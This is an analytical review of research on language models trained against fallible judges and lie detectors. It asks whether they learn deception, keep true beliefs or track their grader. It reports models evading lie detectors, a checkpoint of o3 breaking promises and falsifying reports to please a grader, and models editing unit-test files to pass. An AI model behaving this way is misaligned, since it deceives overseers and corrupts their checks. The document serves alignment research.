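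Policies did find them when the detector was weaker. At a detection rate of 70%, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave deceptive answers to 30% of test prompts before this training, 47% after supervised fine-tuning and 74% after reinforcement learning. The deceptive answer had been preferred in only about 30% of the comparisons in the training data.

The evidence that larger models do better is also weaker at low detection rates. In the Llama family, undetected deception fell with size at all five rates tested. The trend was robust at rates of 80% and above, but at lower rates it was only marginally significant and depended on a single run of the largest model. The Qwen models showed no significant trend at 70% or below.

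In separate runs that used the models' own answers as training data, with detection rates of 60 to 64%, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model deceived on 84% of test prompts. The 70-billion-parameter model, almost nine times larger, deceived only slightly less often, on 78%.

### Better detectors or more honest starting models

When the detector was good, undetected deception fell with model size, but improvements in the detector probably don't explain this. Detectors did generally improve with size, which may be because larger models' activations separate lies from truthful answers more cleanly. But the researchers compared models at the same detection rate, so a better detector mainly meant fewer false alarms. False alarms don't affect the training labels, because they only send truthful answers to the careful reviewer, who gives them the same reward as before.

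Another experiment suggests that false alarms matter little. In a variant of the method, the researchers gave every flagged answer a reward of −1, even if it was truthful. They then used a detector trained on different data, which wrongly flagged about half of the truthful answers for the 8-billion-parameter model. The rate of undetected deception was still close to that of the standard method.

A better detector could still lower the measured rate without making the model more honest, because the rate counts only lies that get past a detector with a fixed threshold. But the researchers found that policies trained with good detectors also told few detected lies, so most of the improvement seems to be real honesty.

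The reward models' results were closer to the fruit trend. When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models were better at scoring undetected lies above truthful answers, which means they learned the fallible labeller's weakness more accurately. This is some of the best evidence that larger models pick up more of a judge's mistakes, even though the study's main result suggests the opposite.

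The larger models were more honest to begin with, which seems to have offset this. Before any training on these examples, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. Some of this difference is in competence, because small models often made up details and the automatic evaluator counted that as deception. The KL penalty then helps preserve the difference in the trained policies.

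The researchers used a regression to separate the effects of the reference model's own deceptiveness and the reward model's preference for undetected lies. Both predicted how deceptive the policy became. In twelve of the fourteen groups of runs, the two effects did not differ significantly in size, though some groups were too small to reveal a difference. The researchers didn't vary either factor independently, so some other effect of model size could have influenced both.

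The detection rates may not carry over to real use. The researchers measured them mostly on lies that other models had written in advance or that a prompt had asked for. When the models lied without being told to, the detector flagged only 9% of the lies told by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% of those told by the 70-billion-parameter one. Many of these lies were subtle, and some disclosed nearly as much as the truthful answer. Still, these results give no sign that unprompted lies are easier to catch when they come from larger models. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* also concedes that the task is somewhat contrived, because anyone who reads the background facts can spot the lie.

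How honest a policy becomes also depends on training choices unrelated to its size. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, which introduced the method, found that a stronger KL penalty kept policies more honest, especially when the detector missed many lies. Policies also stayed more honest when they learned directly from a fixed set of answers than when they trained by reinforcement learning, which lets a policy discover lies that the detector misses. A strong penalty preserves more honesty in a model that was more honest to begin with, so larger models could look better than smaller ones under a strong penalty and lose that advantage under a weak one.

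## Whether the model still knows the truth

A policy that tells a mistaken judge that apples are square may still know that they are round, or training may have changed what it believes. The size trend means that larger policies lie more if they still know the truth, but only that they learn bad data faster if training has overwritten what they knew. A developer might also be able to recover the truth from a policy, but only if the policy still knows it.

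A fruit policy can get a true answer from the passage it is given or from what it learned about fruit before this training. It could lose its knowledge of apples and still read passages correctly, or the reverse, so the two need separate tests.

### Reversing the passage

To test what a model believed, Hofstätter and colleagues reversed the meaning of the passage it was given. They counted the model as lying if its answer also reversed and was false both times. A model has to understand the passage to contradict it reliably. But a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will also give two wrong answers a quarter of the time, so a few examples prove little. The group found many cases of lying by this test, even in models as small as GPT-Neo 1.3B. They thought lying was more common in larger models but did not count the cases.

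Even a clear increase with size would be hard to interpret, because reading accuracy limits this test as it limits the targeting score. A policy that always contradicts what it reads would be wrong both times in 42% of cases (0.65²) if it read 65% of passages correctly, and in 90% (0.95²) if it read 95% correctly.

The group's main example is also less clear than it looks. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 a passage saying that apples are low in potassium and asked whether they are high in potassium. It wrongly answered yes. In the other version, they reversed both the passage and the question, so the passage said that apples are high in potassium and the question was whether they are low. GPT-3.5 correctly answered no, but added that apples are not a good source of potassium, which contradicted the passage. The explanation changed with the passage, as the test requires, but the direct answer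 was wrong only the first time.

A model can register what a passage says without believing it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed false facts in a model's prompt and counted the model as believing one only if it acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. Before any special training, the model did so on only 9% of simple questions. It often went along with a false fact, but almost always attributed it to the prompt. The reversal test therefore shows that a policy is misreporting its passage, but not what the policy believes about real apples. The misreporting may be enough to call the answer a lie, since the question was about the passage.

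### When the answer stays the same

GPT-3.5 answered that bananas are green whether the passage said they were yellow or green. A model would do this if it believed bananas were green, or if it knew they were yellow but had memorized "green" as an answer the judge approves. Memorization is plausible because the training set contained many near-copies of the same fruit questions. Even an honest model can ignore the passage and answer "yellow" both times if it is sure enough that bananas are yellow.

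The group used scenarios for such cases, and GPT-3.5's answers to the two banana scenarios they describe conflict. In one, Jack wants to paint something with his young daughter, who likes fruit and whose favourite colour is yellow. Asked to suggest a banana or an apple, GPT-3.5 chose the apple, as if bananas were not yellow. In the other, an artist wants to add a splash of yellow to a still life that already includes flowers and a skull, and GPT-3.5 chose the banana.

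Hofstätter and colleagues interpret the first choice as agreeing with the model's stated belief and the second as revealing a lie. But a model that picked at random would give conflicting answers half the time. The scenarios are also questions about fruit, the topic on which training had rewarded wrong answers. Choosing the apple may be another wrong answer the model learned in training, in which case it is not evidence of what the model believes.

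The group argues that larger models hold the same belief across different settings, so a scenario can reveal what a model believed when it answered the original question. However, they measured this consistency in models that had not been trained on the fruit data, and the banana scenarios are a reason to doubt that it survives that training.

### Asking whether the model is sure

The "Are you sure?" test used passages, questions and answers from the test set, so the policies were not defending answers they had written. GPT-3.5 rejected a true answer about apples that GPT-4 had written. Only GPT-3.5's replies are useful, since the smaller policies answered roughly at random.

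GPT-3.5's replies about fruit don't show whether the model still knows the truth. A model that sincerely believed apples were square would reaffirm "square" and reject "round", just as a lying model would.

Its replies on other topics are more informative, because training only on fruit had reversed them on every kind of question. Nothing in that training could have given it a false belief about, say, how old Emma was when she moved to the United States. To get such questions systematically wrong, it had to compare the answer with the passage and then give the wrong verdict. It could evidently still tell true answers from false ones. (At the intermediate error shares, the reversal was more confined to fruit.)

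A follow-up question can sometimes get a model to admit a lie. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers in a way that removed the pressure to lie, and its admissions and denials matched their classification in 83.6% of cases. Like their neutral belief questions, this method doesn't work for a fruit policy, because its pressure to lie came from training.

### Two correct examples

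The two-shot results are better evidence that the models can still read. Two correct examples in the prompt, one about a bank's acquisition and one about a hooded figure, raised the truthfulness of the fruit-only policies to 47.65% for Llama 2 7B and 26.55% for GPT-3.5.

Two examples can't teach a model to read, so Llama must have kept much of that ability throughout. The examples probably changed which habit it followed. Hofstätter and colleagues report that truthfulness rose even on fruit questions, but they give no separate figure, so it is unclear how far Llama recovered on them. Half the test questions were about fruit, so Llama could have reached its new score by answering about 80% of ordinary questions and 15% of fruit questions truthfully, or about 48% of each.

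The result is weak evidence about whether the model kept its earlier knowledge of fruit, because the passages contain the answers. A model that had really come to believe that apples are square could still find the word "round" in a passage and repeat it. To test the model's own knowledge, the group would have needed to ask the same questions without the passages.

GPT-3.5's replies to "Are you sure?" show that it could still recognize true answers on every topic. How far a policy recovers depends on both what it knows and how easily a prompt can override its trained habit. GPT-3.5's smaller improvement therefore does not mean that it had lost more knowledge, and recovery is a poor way to compare retained knowledge across model sizes.

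### Training on answers of graded wrongness

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested knowledge that doesn't come from a passage. They had models write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite them three times to make them more wrong. Another model rated the answers, and the researchers sorted them into five levels of wrongness. In the trivia set, a mildly wrong answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one at the highest level said it was floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately.

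Three tests measured the trained models' beliefs. When the models answered new questions freely, their answers were about as wrong as those they had trained on. On multiple-choice questions that offered the true answer alongside one from each level, the models still gave the true answer the highest probability. The third test used a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations whether the model represents a statement as true. The more wrong the training answers were, the less accurately the probe distinguished answers of that kind from true ones.

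The multiple-choice results suggest that the models still knew the truth, while the probe results suggest that some of that knowledge had changed. Neither result is conclusive. Training used only free answers, so the models may have been truthful on multiple-choice questions because the new habit didn't carry over to them. In that case, the models would still have known the truth, but it would be unclear how much they would use it elsewhere.

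A further experiment shows that training a model on a false claim can change what it believes or only what it says. The researchers chose 12 facts that the model already believed, such as the outcome of the Brexit referendum, and had a model write two sets of false answers about each. For one set, they told the writing model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before training, so the trained models saw only questions and answers. Both sets led models to state the falsehood. But by the probe's measure, most models trained on the second set came to believe it, while those trained on the first were more likely to keep believing the truth.

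The fruit data was closer to the first version. Its passages stated the truth next to answers that contradicted it, and the judge approved of false answers in general, so the model had no coherent alternative to believe. The claim that apples are square is also hard to implant. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 40,000 documents per false fact. The models often came to believe plausible falsehoods, but one trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems and could still identify it as false when asked to criticize a text. About 2,600 short questions seem unlikely to implant a false belief more deeply. Lying is therefore the more probable explanation for fruit answers that contradict basic knowledge, though perhaps not for obscure ones about plant families.

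Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also found that models were more broadly misaligned the more they still believed the truth. In models trained on the first version, surviving belief across the 12 facts correlated with misaligned answers to unrelated questions at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. They think the conflict between what a model says and what it believes causes the misalignment. If so, a fruit policy that lies could behave worse on unrelated matters than one that is sincerely wrong. But the two versions also differed in wording, and in the second, misalignment rose more slowly with surviving belief, so a misalignment score can't replace a test of belief.

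None of this shows whether size matters. The researchers repeated the graded experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-31B but did not analyse the results by size. Qwen2.5-7B is from an earlier generation than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemma is from a different developer. Comparing these models would not isolate the effect of size, just as comparing GPT-Neo with GPT-3.5 does not.

### Looking for the truth inside the model

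Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence on size in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. They then trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest questions, where the models' answers were unreliable. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between a probe that followed Bob's errors and one that followed the truth. Across methods, probes recovered more of the gap in more capable base models.

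This supports the idea that larger policies keep more of the truth while saying something false. However, each model also trained on Alice's correct answers to the same kinds of question, so its training favored keeping them. A fruit policy never receives a reward for a true answer about fruit. Probes also generally recovered less after full fine-tuning than after LoRA, and GPT-Neo 350M was the only fruit policy with full fine-tuning, so it could have lost more of the truth for reasons unrelated to its size.

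Probes can also respond to properties other than truth, such as whether a response complied with instructions or how likely the model was to produce it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found this in many of the eight probes it tested. Training on false answers makes those answers more likely, so a probe that partly measures likelihood would rate them as truer even if the model's beliefs had not changed. This might explain some of the disagreement in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' results.

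*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes work across most types of truth but fail on sycophantic lies, which tell people what they want to hear. Training one probe on all the types together largely fixed this. A falsehood aimed at a mistaken judge is much like a sycophantic lie, so a probe for fruit policies should also be trained on examples of such lies.

A failed probe doesn't prove that the model no longer represents the truth, either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns against drawing this conclusion even when a probe does worse than chance. It recommends applying one unchanged probe to every condition and comparing it with probes refitted to each. Some evidence supports using an unchanged probe after training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that probes fitted to a base model worked almost as well on its post-trained version, though ordinary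 post-training doesn't systematically reward falsehoods.

### Whether larger models have more consistent beliefs

A policy can only contradict a belief it has. Hofstätter and colleagues concluded that beliefs become more consistent with model size, but their tests were small. One used paraphrases of ten questions, and the other used twelve claims with ten scenarios each. The original davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, was consistent on fewer than 10% of the paraphrases and about 50% of the scenarios, no better than chance. Instruction-tuned versions of davinci reached up to 75% and 80%, better than GPT-3.5. Worked examples or room to reason also helped, and raised GPT-4 above 90% on both tests. Much of the improvement therefore came from something other than size. The group also suspected that small models were inconsistent mainly because they didn't know the answers.

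In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward and colleagues found a weaker pattern. They checked whether a model that accepts "birds have wings" and "a blackbird is a bird" also accepts "blackbirds have wings". Among models from the same developer, the larger ones often did somewhat better:

| Models, roughly from smaller to larger | Coherent answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 75.3%, 84.7% |
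| Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 80.0%, 83.1%, 84.0% |
| Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Mixtral 8x22B | 76.0%, 73.7%, 83.5% |

But Claude Instant 1.2, an older and lighter model, had the highest score, 88.6%. Coherence also correlated with accuracy (0.83), so it may largely reflect how many of the facts a model knows.

The two studies are compatible if consistency rises quickly once models know the relevant facts and then levels off. The 2023 tests included models that scored at chance, whereas every model in the later test scored above 70%. If so, a lack of settled beliefs would matter only for the smallest fruit policies, and Llama 2 7B would differ little from anything larger.

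### Knowing more and being more honest

The MASK benchmark shows why greater knowledge can make a model look less honest. Its definition of lying requires a consistent belief, so a model without one is scored as not lying. Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed the benchmark's consistency checks more often, which means they can be counted as lying in more cases.

Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on 50% of questions and contradicts 40% of those beliefs under pressure, while a large model has consistent beliefs on 90% and contradicts 30%. The small model lies on 20% of all questions and the large one on 27%. The large model lies more overall even though it is less likely to contradict a belief it holds. This could explain some of the negative correlation between training compute and honesty. A normalized score, which counts only questions where the model has a belief,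 avoids the problem. A study of lying in fruit policies would need the same correction.

Newer results on MASK and similar tests are mixed on the effect of size. In *DeepSight* (2026), open models with more than 30 billion parameters were more honest on MASK than smaller ones, averaging 0.47 against 0.40. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that larger open models were generally more accurate but not consistently more honest. For instance, Qwen 2.5 7B had a higher honesty score than Llama 3.1 8B (60.1% against 56.2%) despite being much less accurate (50.1% against 64.4%).

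Other differences between models can matter more than their size. In the same study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 74.2% for honesty without extended reasoning and 69.0% with it. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports scores of around 45% for Code World Model and most others, but 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. That gap is probably too large for greater knowledge to explain. How a developer trains a model to behave under pressure seems a more likely cause.

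None of these benchmarks shows whether larger fruit policies would keep their true beliefs during training, or how often they would contradict those beliefs to please a judge.

### A measurement that would decide the question

A decisive experiment would train models of several sizes from one family against the same mistaken judge, then compare policies that give the same number of false answers about fruit. Before training, the researchers would record which fruit facts each model knew without being given a passage. After training, they would test each model on the same facts in ways that don't resemble the training questions.

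Slocum and colleagues provide a template for testing how deeply a model believes something. They check whether the model uses the belief in related tasks, whether the belief survives challenges, and whether the model represents it internally as it represents genuine knowledge. For example, after teaching a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, they ask it to write code for a smart oven. They also tell the model that its training included something false and ask what it really believes. For the apple policy, a suitable task might be designing a tray for shipping apples.

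Each size would need two reference models. One is the original model, which knows the truth. The other is a copy trained on documents that present the falsehoods as part of a coherent world, so that it sincerely believes them. If p is the share of indirect tasks on which a model relies on the truth, the policy's retained knowledge is

(p_policy − p_believer) / (p_original − p_believer).

A score of 1 means that the policy's knowledge is intact, and 0 means that it is as mistaken as the believer. Suppose a large original model relies on the truth in 95% of tasks, its believer in 15% and its policy in 79%, which gives the policy a score of 0.80. If the figures for a small model are 70%, 20% and 45%, its policy scores 0.50. Each policy is compared with its own original model and believer, so the larger model gets no advantage from being better at the tasks. The falsehoods would have to be plausible,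 because a model trained to believe in square apples might not believe in them consistently enough to serve as a reference.

A policy could still fail the indirect tasks without holding a false belief, because it has learned to be wrong whenever fruit comes up. Its errors would help to distinguish the two cases. A policy that believes apples are square should call them square in every task, while one that is merely avoiding the truth might call them square in one task and triangular in the next. The researchers could also examine the model's internals. Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in a model's middle layers as it produced an answer. These words were prominent when the original model processed a falsehood it recognized, but not when a model processed a falsehood it had been trained to believe.

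If retained knowledge rises with size among policies that give equally many false answers, larger policies are lying more. If it stays level, larger policies may learn the false answers from fewer of the judge's mistakes, but they are no more likely to disbelieve those answers. If it falls, training is changing the beliefs of larger policies more than those of smaller ones.

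## Whether the model tracks the judge or only a rule about topics

If a policy still knows that apples are round but answers otherwise, it may have a model of the judge, meaning an internal representation of what the judge believes or rewards, and choose its answers to match. Or it may have learned only that questions about fruit call for wrong answers. Only a policy with a model of the judge could exploit mistakes that never came up in training. A policy that had learned just the rule about fruit would keep answering falsely about fruit even after someone had corrected the judge.

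### Different rules with the same reward

A policy can win the fruit judge's approval every time by answering wrongly about fruit and truthfully about everything else, without representing the judge at all. A policy that predicts the judge's verdict on each possible answer, then gives the answer with the best verdict, gets exactly the same reward. Training on these questions can favour one policy over the other only because one is easier to learn.

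The policies that Hofstätter and colleagues trained only on fruit questions behaved as if they had learned an even simpler rule, to answer everything falsely. This lost them the mistaken judge's approval on ordinary questions, but it doesn't show that they had no model of the judge. A policy that had dealt with the judge only on fruit might have modelled it as wrong about everything.

The experiment could hardly have revealed such a model anyway. The prompts never mentioned a judge, and the judge's mistakes followed no wider pattern that a policy could have used to predict new ones. To tell the rules apart, researchers need to change what the policy believes about the judge while leaving the question alone. Suppose the policy learns, from some source other than its reward, that someone has corrected the judge's views on fruit, or that the judge is also mistaken about cars:

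| What the policy has learned | Fruit question, judge mistaken about fruit | Fruit question, judge since corrected | Car question, judge mistaken about cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer falsely | False | False | False |
| Answer falsely about fruit | False | False | True |
| Give the answer the judge would approve | False | True | False |

The fruit experiment covers only the first column of answers, where all three rows agree. (The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues worried about belongs in the last row.)

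### Two copies with opposite beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the other columns. Felix Hofstätter, the first author of the fruit experiment, is a co-author. The paper calls the judge a grader and defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Changing a reward-seeking model's beliefs about the grader should therefore change what it does.

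The obvious way to change those beliefs is to describe the grader in the prompt, and it sometimes works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, gives an example in which a user asked a model for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. But a capable model may disbelieve a strange claim about its grader, or think the claim is a test and behave well for that reason. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

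Højmark and colleagues therefore instilled the beliefs by fine-tuning each model on synthetic documents that presented claims as true, a method Slocum and colleagues had used to implant false facts. The claims were about what various parties prefer, with about 4,600 documents for each preference. None of the documents showed an AI acting on a preference, because the model might then have imitated that AI without caring about the grader.

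Most of the experiments used harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to build a Python list with an explicit loop or with a list comprehension, which does the same job in a single line. Suppose the documents say only that the grader prefers comprehensions, and the model starts writing more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too and be trying to help the users.

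This problem came up in early trials. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership endorsed EU law and switched to comprehensions.

The solution was to set the grader against somebody else. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The grader gap is then

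rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops − rate of comprehensions when the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions.

If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both parties has a gap near zero. A model can no longer serve users by following the grader, because in the documents users want the opposite. The researchers ran the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with a fictional EU regulation that they expected to matter little. For most comparisons they converted the rates to log-odds, so that an effect would still show when a rate was already close to 0 or 100%.

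To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps matched the party each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to that version's weaker training and to the original model, which already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it means a small gap in the grader's favour doesn't prove that a model cares about the grader most.

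### From early to late checkpoints of o3

The main subject was OpenAI's o3. The researchers had four checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions of disagreement.

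Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of users, the leadership and EU law grew between the early and late checkpoints. Gaps between the other parties changed little by comparison. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involves a promise to a supervisor. It was smaller and less certain on programming exercises in a realistic working environment and on coding problems that contain a moral dilemma. On these tasks, the gap may have fallen slightly for some pairings.

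One reason may be that the models didn't always recall the documents during the tasks. This could also distort the trend over training. Suppose a checkpoint sides with the grader by 40 points when it recalls the documents and shows no gap when it doesn't. If it recalls them on a quarter of tasks, the overall gap is 10 points. If a later checkpoint recalls them on three quarters of tasks, the gap is 30 points, even though its tendency to side with the grader when it recalls them hasn't changed. The flat gaps between other parties don't exclude this explanation, since better recall can't widen a gap between two parties that the model treats alike. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, including longer reasoning in later checkpoints, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

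The results on honesty are more striking. In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the job without the tool. The researchers gave one copy documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. These are the rates at which the copies broke the promise, based on about 300 runs each:

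| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied the model's odds of breaking its promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. But when it believed the grader wanted honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one, even though its documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. So further training hadn't simply made the model less honest. The researchers found the same pattern in a second task, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator.

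In a transcript the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader probably runs unit tests (automatic checks of whether code works), made the promise and broke it. A rule like "break promises in coding tasks" would not explain this, because the copy with the opposite beliefs faced the same task and usually kept the promise.

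The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task did little to raise the rate. Nearly all of the difference between the two copies came from a lower rate in the one that believed the grader wanted honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient to the model, whichever behavior they said the grader rewarded.

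The comparison between the two copies is still valid despite this problem, since both were trained on a great deal of text about honesty, but the individual rates are much less informative. The late checkpoint may already have learned to expect graders to reward finished tasks, in which case the documents added nothing new. The early checkpoint's behaviour clearly changed after training on the documents, so it retained something from them, but it may have retained the emphasis on honesty and not who wanted it.

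### Models trained to cheat

Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The reward depended only on passing unit tests, and both models learned to pass by editing the test files. This behaviour, called reward hacking, doesn't have to involve any thought about a grader. A model could learn to disable difficult tests purely by habit, much as a fruit policy could learn to contradict passages.

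After this training, the grader gap in gpt-oss-120b's use of list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, averaged over the three opposing parties. In Kimi K2.5, an open model from a different developer, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had taken to cheating more thoroughly. A habit of editing test files wouldn't make a model write more comprehensions, and the documents never mentioned test files. Both models seem to have learned a more general tendency to do what they believe a grader wants, though Kimi's was slight. The two models can't be compared in absolute terms, because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to Kimi.

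Another experiment shows why researchers should vary what the grader rewards, not just whether there is a grader. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find. It cheated freely on similar tasks, but on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading, such as a request to help with a terrorist plot, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It did worse only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

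A rule about topics could produce this behavior just as well as awareness of a judge could, with "graded tasks" in place of "fruit". The model could follow such a rule without any idea of what the grader thinks. Højmark and colleagues' method is harder to pass this way, because both copies of a model believe there is a grader and differ only in what they believe it prefers.

### Why varied training might favour tracking the judge

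Redwood Research's behavioral selection model gives a general account of why a policy might learn to model its judge even when a simple rule earns full reward. On this account, a pattern of thinking spreads during training to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets it selected, but how common it ends up also depends on how likely it was at the start.

The selection part has an exact form. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a training step changes the average level of any trait by

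ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The last term accounts for changes in an answer's trait score, and it is zero when the trait depends only on the answer. Biologists use the same formula, the Price equation, to describe how traits spread under natural selection.

Suppose that 20% of a policy's answers contain reasoning about what the judge wants, and that a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as probable and all other answers 0.95 times as probable. The covariance is 0.04, so the share rises to 24%. This can happen without the reward targeting the reasoning, as long as answers that contain it tend to score well. If no answer contains such reasoning, the reward can't make it more common.

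The equation cannot predict anything by itself, because ω includes the probabilities after the step. It describes how a trait spread, but does not determine whether reasoning about the judge will correlate with high reward.

In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned an answer that another person had suggested, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion on the test questions. Presumably even suggestions that were right half of the time were more reliable than such a small model's arithmetic.

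So even a very small model can learn to go along with somebody else's opinion when doing so is rewarded often enough. But it can copy a letter from a prompt without having a model of another person. The policy's answer changes whenever the suggestion changes, so if the suggestion came from a judge, the policy would look like it was tracking the judge. This is another reason to keep the judge's opinion out of the prompt when testing for a model of the judge.

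*Physics of RL*, a blog post from early 2026, explains how the variety of training could matter. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model in which every answer either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. At its core is something like the replicator equation from evolutionary theory. In its standard form, if p is the share of answers that involve such reasoning, p changes at a rate proportional to

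p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ is the average reward of answers with the reasoning and r₀ the average reward of answers without it. The toy model adds that the policy gets better at both ways of answering with practice, and that both can eventually earn full reward. What it learns on one kind of task also carries over, in part, to similar ones.

On a single kind of task, reasoning about reward can win if it earns more from the start and keeps its lead long enough to take over, or if it starts level and improves faster. Otherwise the policy settles on a task-specific habit. With many kinds of task, a habit that works on only one of them gets little practice, while practice at reasoning about reward on each task helps with the rest. More variety therefore favours reasoning about reward, provided that it has an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the habits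 do. In the simulations, more variety could make up for a very low starting probability of reasoning about reward, but each tenfold drop in that probability required roughly ten times as many kinds of task.

The same reasoning applies to mistaken judges. Suppose a policy needs 300 examples to learn a rule for each topic the judge gets wrong, or 3,000 examples to learn to predict the judge in general (both numbers are invented). With one topic, learning the rule takes a tenth as many examples as learning to predict the judge, but with 40 topics, learning the rules takes 12,000 examples, which is four times as many. The fruit experiment had one topic, which is about the least favourable setting for a policy to learn to predict the judge.

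To track the judge, the policy needs both variety and the ability to work out what the judge thinks about a new topic. *Physics of RL* likewise assumes an intelligent enough model and a reward the model can infer. If a researcher flipped the labels on 40 topics chosen at random, learning about 39 of them would not help the policy predict the last. Human mistakes are easier to predict, since someone who believes one popular health myth probably believes others. A larger model probably knows more of these myths, which is one reason to expect size to matter, although none of these studies tests this.

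The post acknowledges that its toy model makes some strong assumptions. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the policy when it does think about reward. One reader replied that the model leaves out the effort of learning a skill. If a policy needs to know the subject anyway to please the judge, it may do better to improve that knowledge than to learn an extra skill as well. Another reader thought it quite plausible that narrow motives make the best strategies easier to find.

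*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, argues that most discussion of how traits spread is still qualitative. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on language models. Measuring policies of several sizes in the same way could show whether training pushes larger ones harder towards tracking the judge.

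### Longer training and larger models

The o3 results come from checkpoints of a single run, so they show what more training did to one model, but not what would have happened with a larger one. Højmark and colleagues expect that models with a better understanding of their own situation will discover reward-seeking more easily, even with the same amount of reinforcement learning. If larger models have that understanding, the effect of size could resemble the effect of training. But size might just as easily help a model learn the many separate rules that make modeling the judge unnecessary.

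The graders in these experiments also held no false beliefs about facts. One favored double quotation marks, and another favored a finished task over a kept promise. A model that follows such a grader is adopting its preference. The fruit policy, by contrast, has to represent the judge as wrong, or at least as believing something that the policy doesn't, which may be harder than remembering a preference. The promise task does involve deception, but the model deceives the supervisor, and the grader rewards the finished work without believing the promise.

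A large grader gap also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model could be pursuing approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. This matters less for the question of size, since any of these motivations could give a policy a reason to model its judge.

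### A test with two judges

The missing experiment would combine the fruit setup with opposite beliefs. Researchers would train policies of several sizes from one family, and each prompt would identify which of two judges will score the answer. The judges would hold different false beliefs about the same things. For example, Judge A might think bananas are blue, and Judge B might think they are red.

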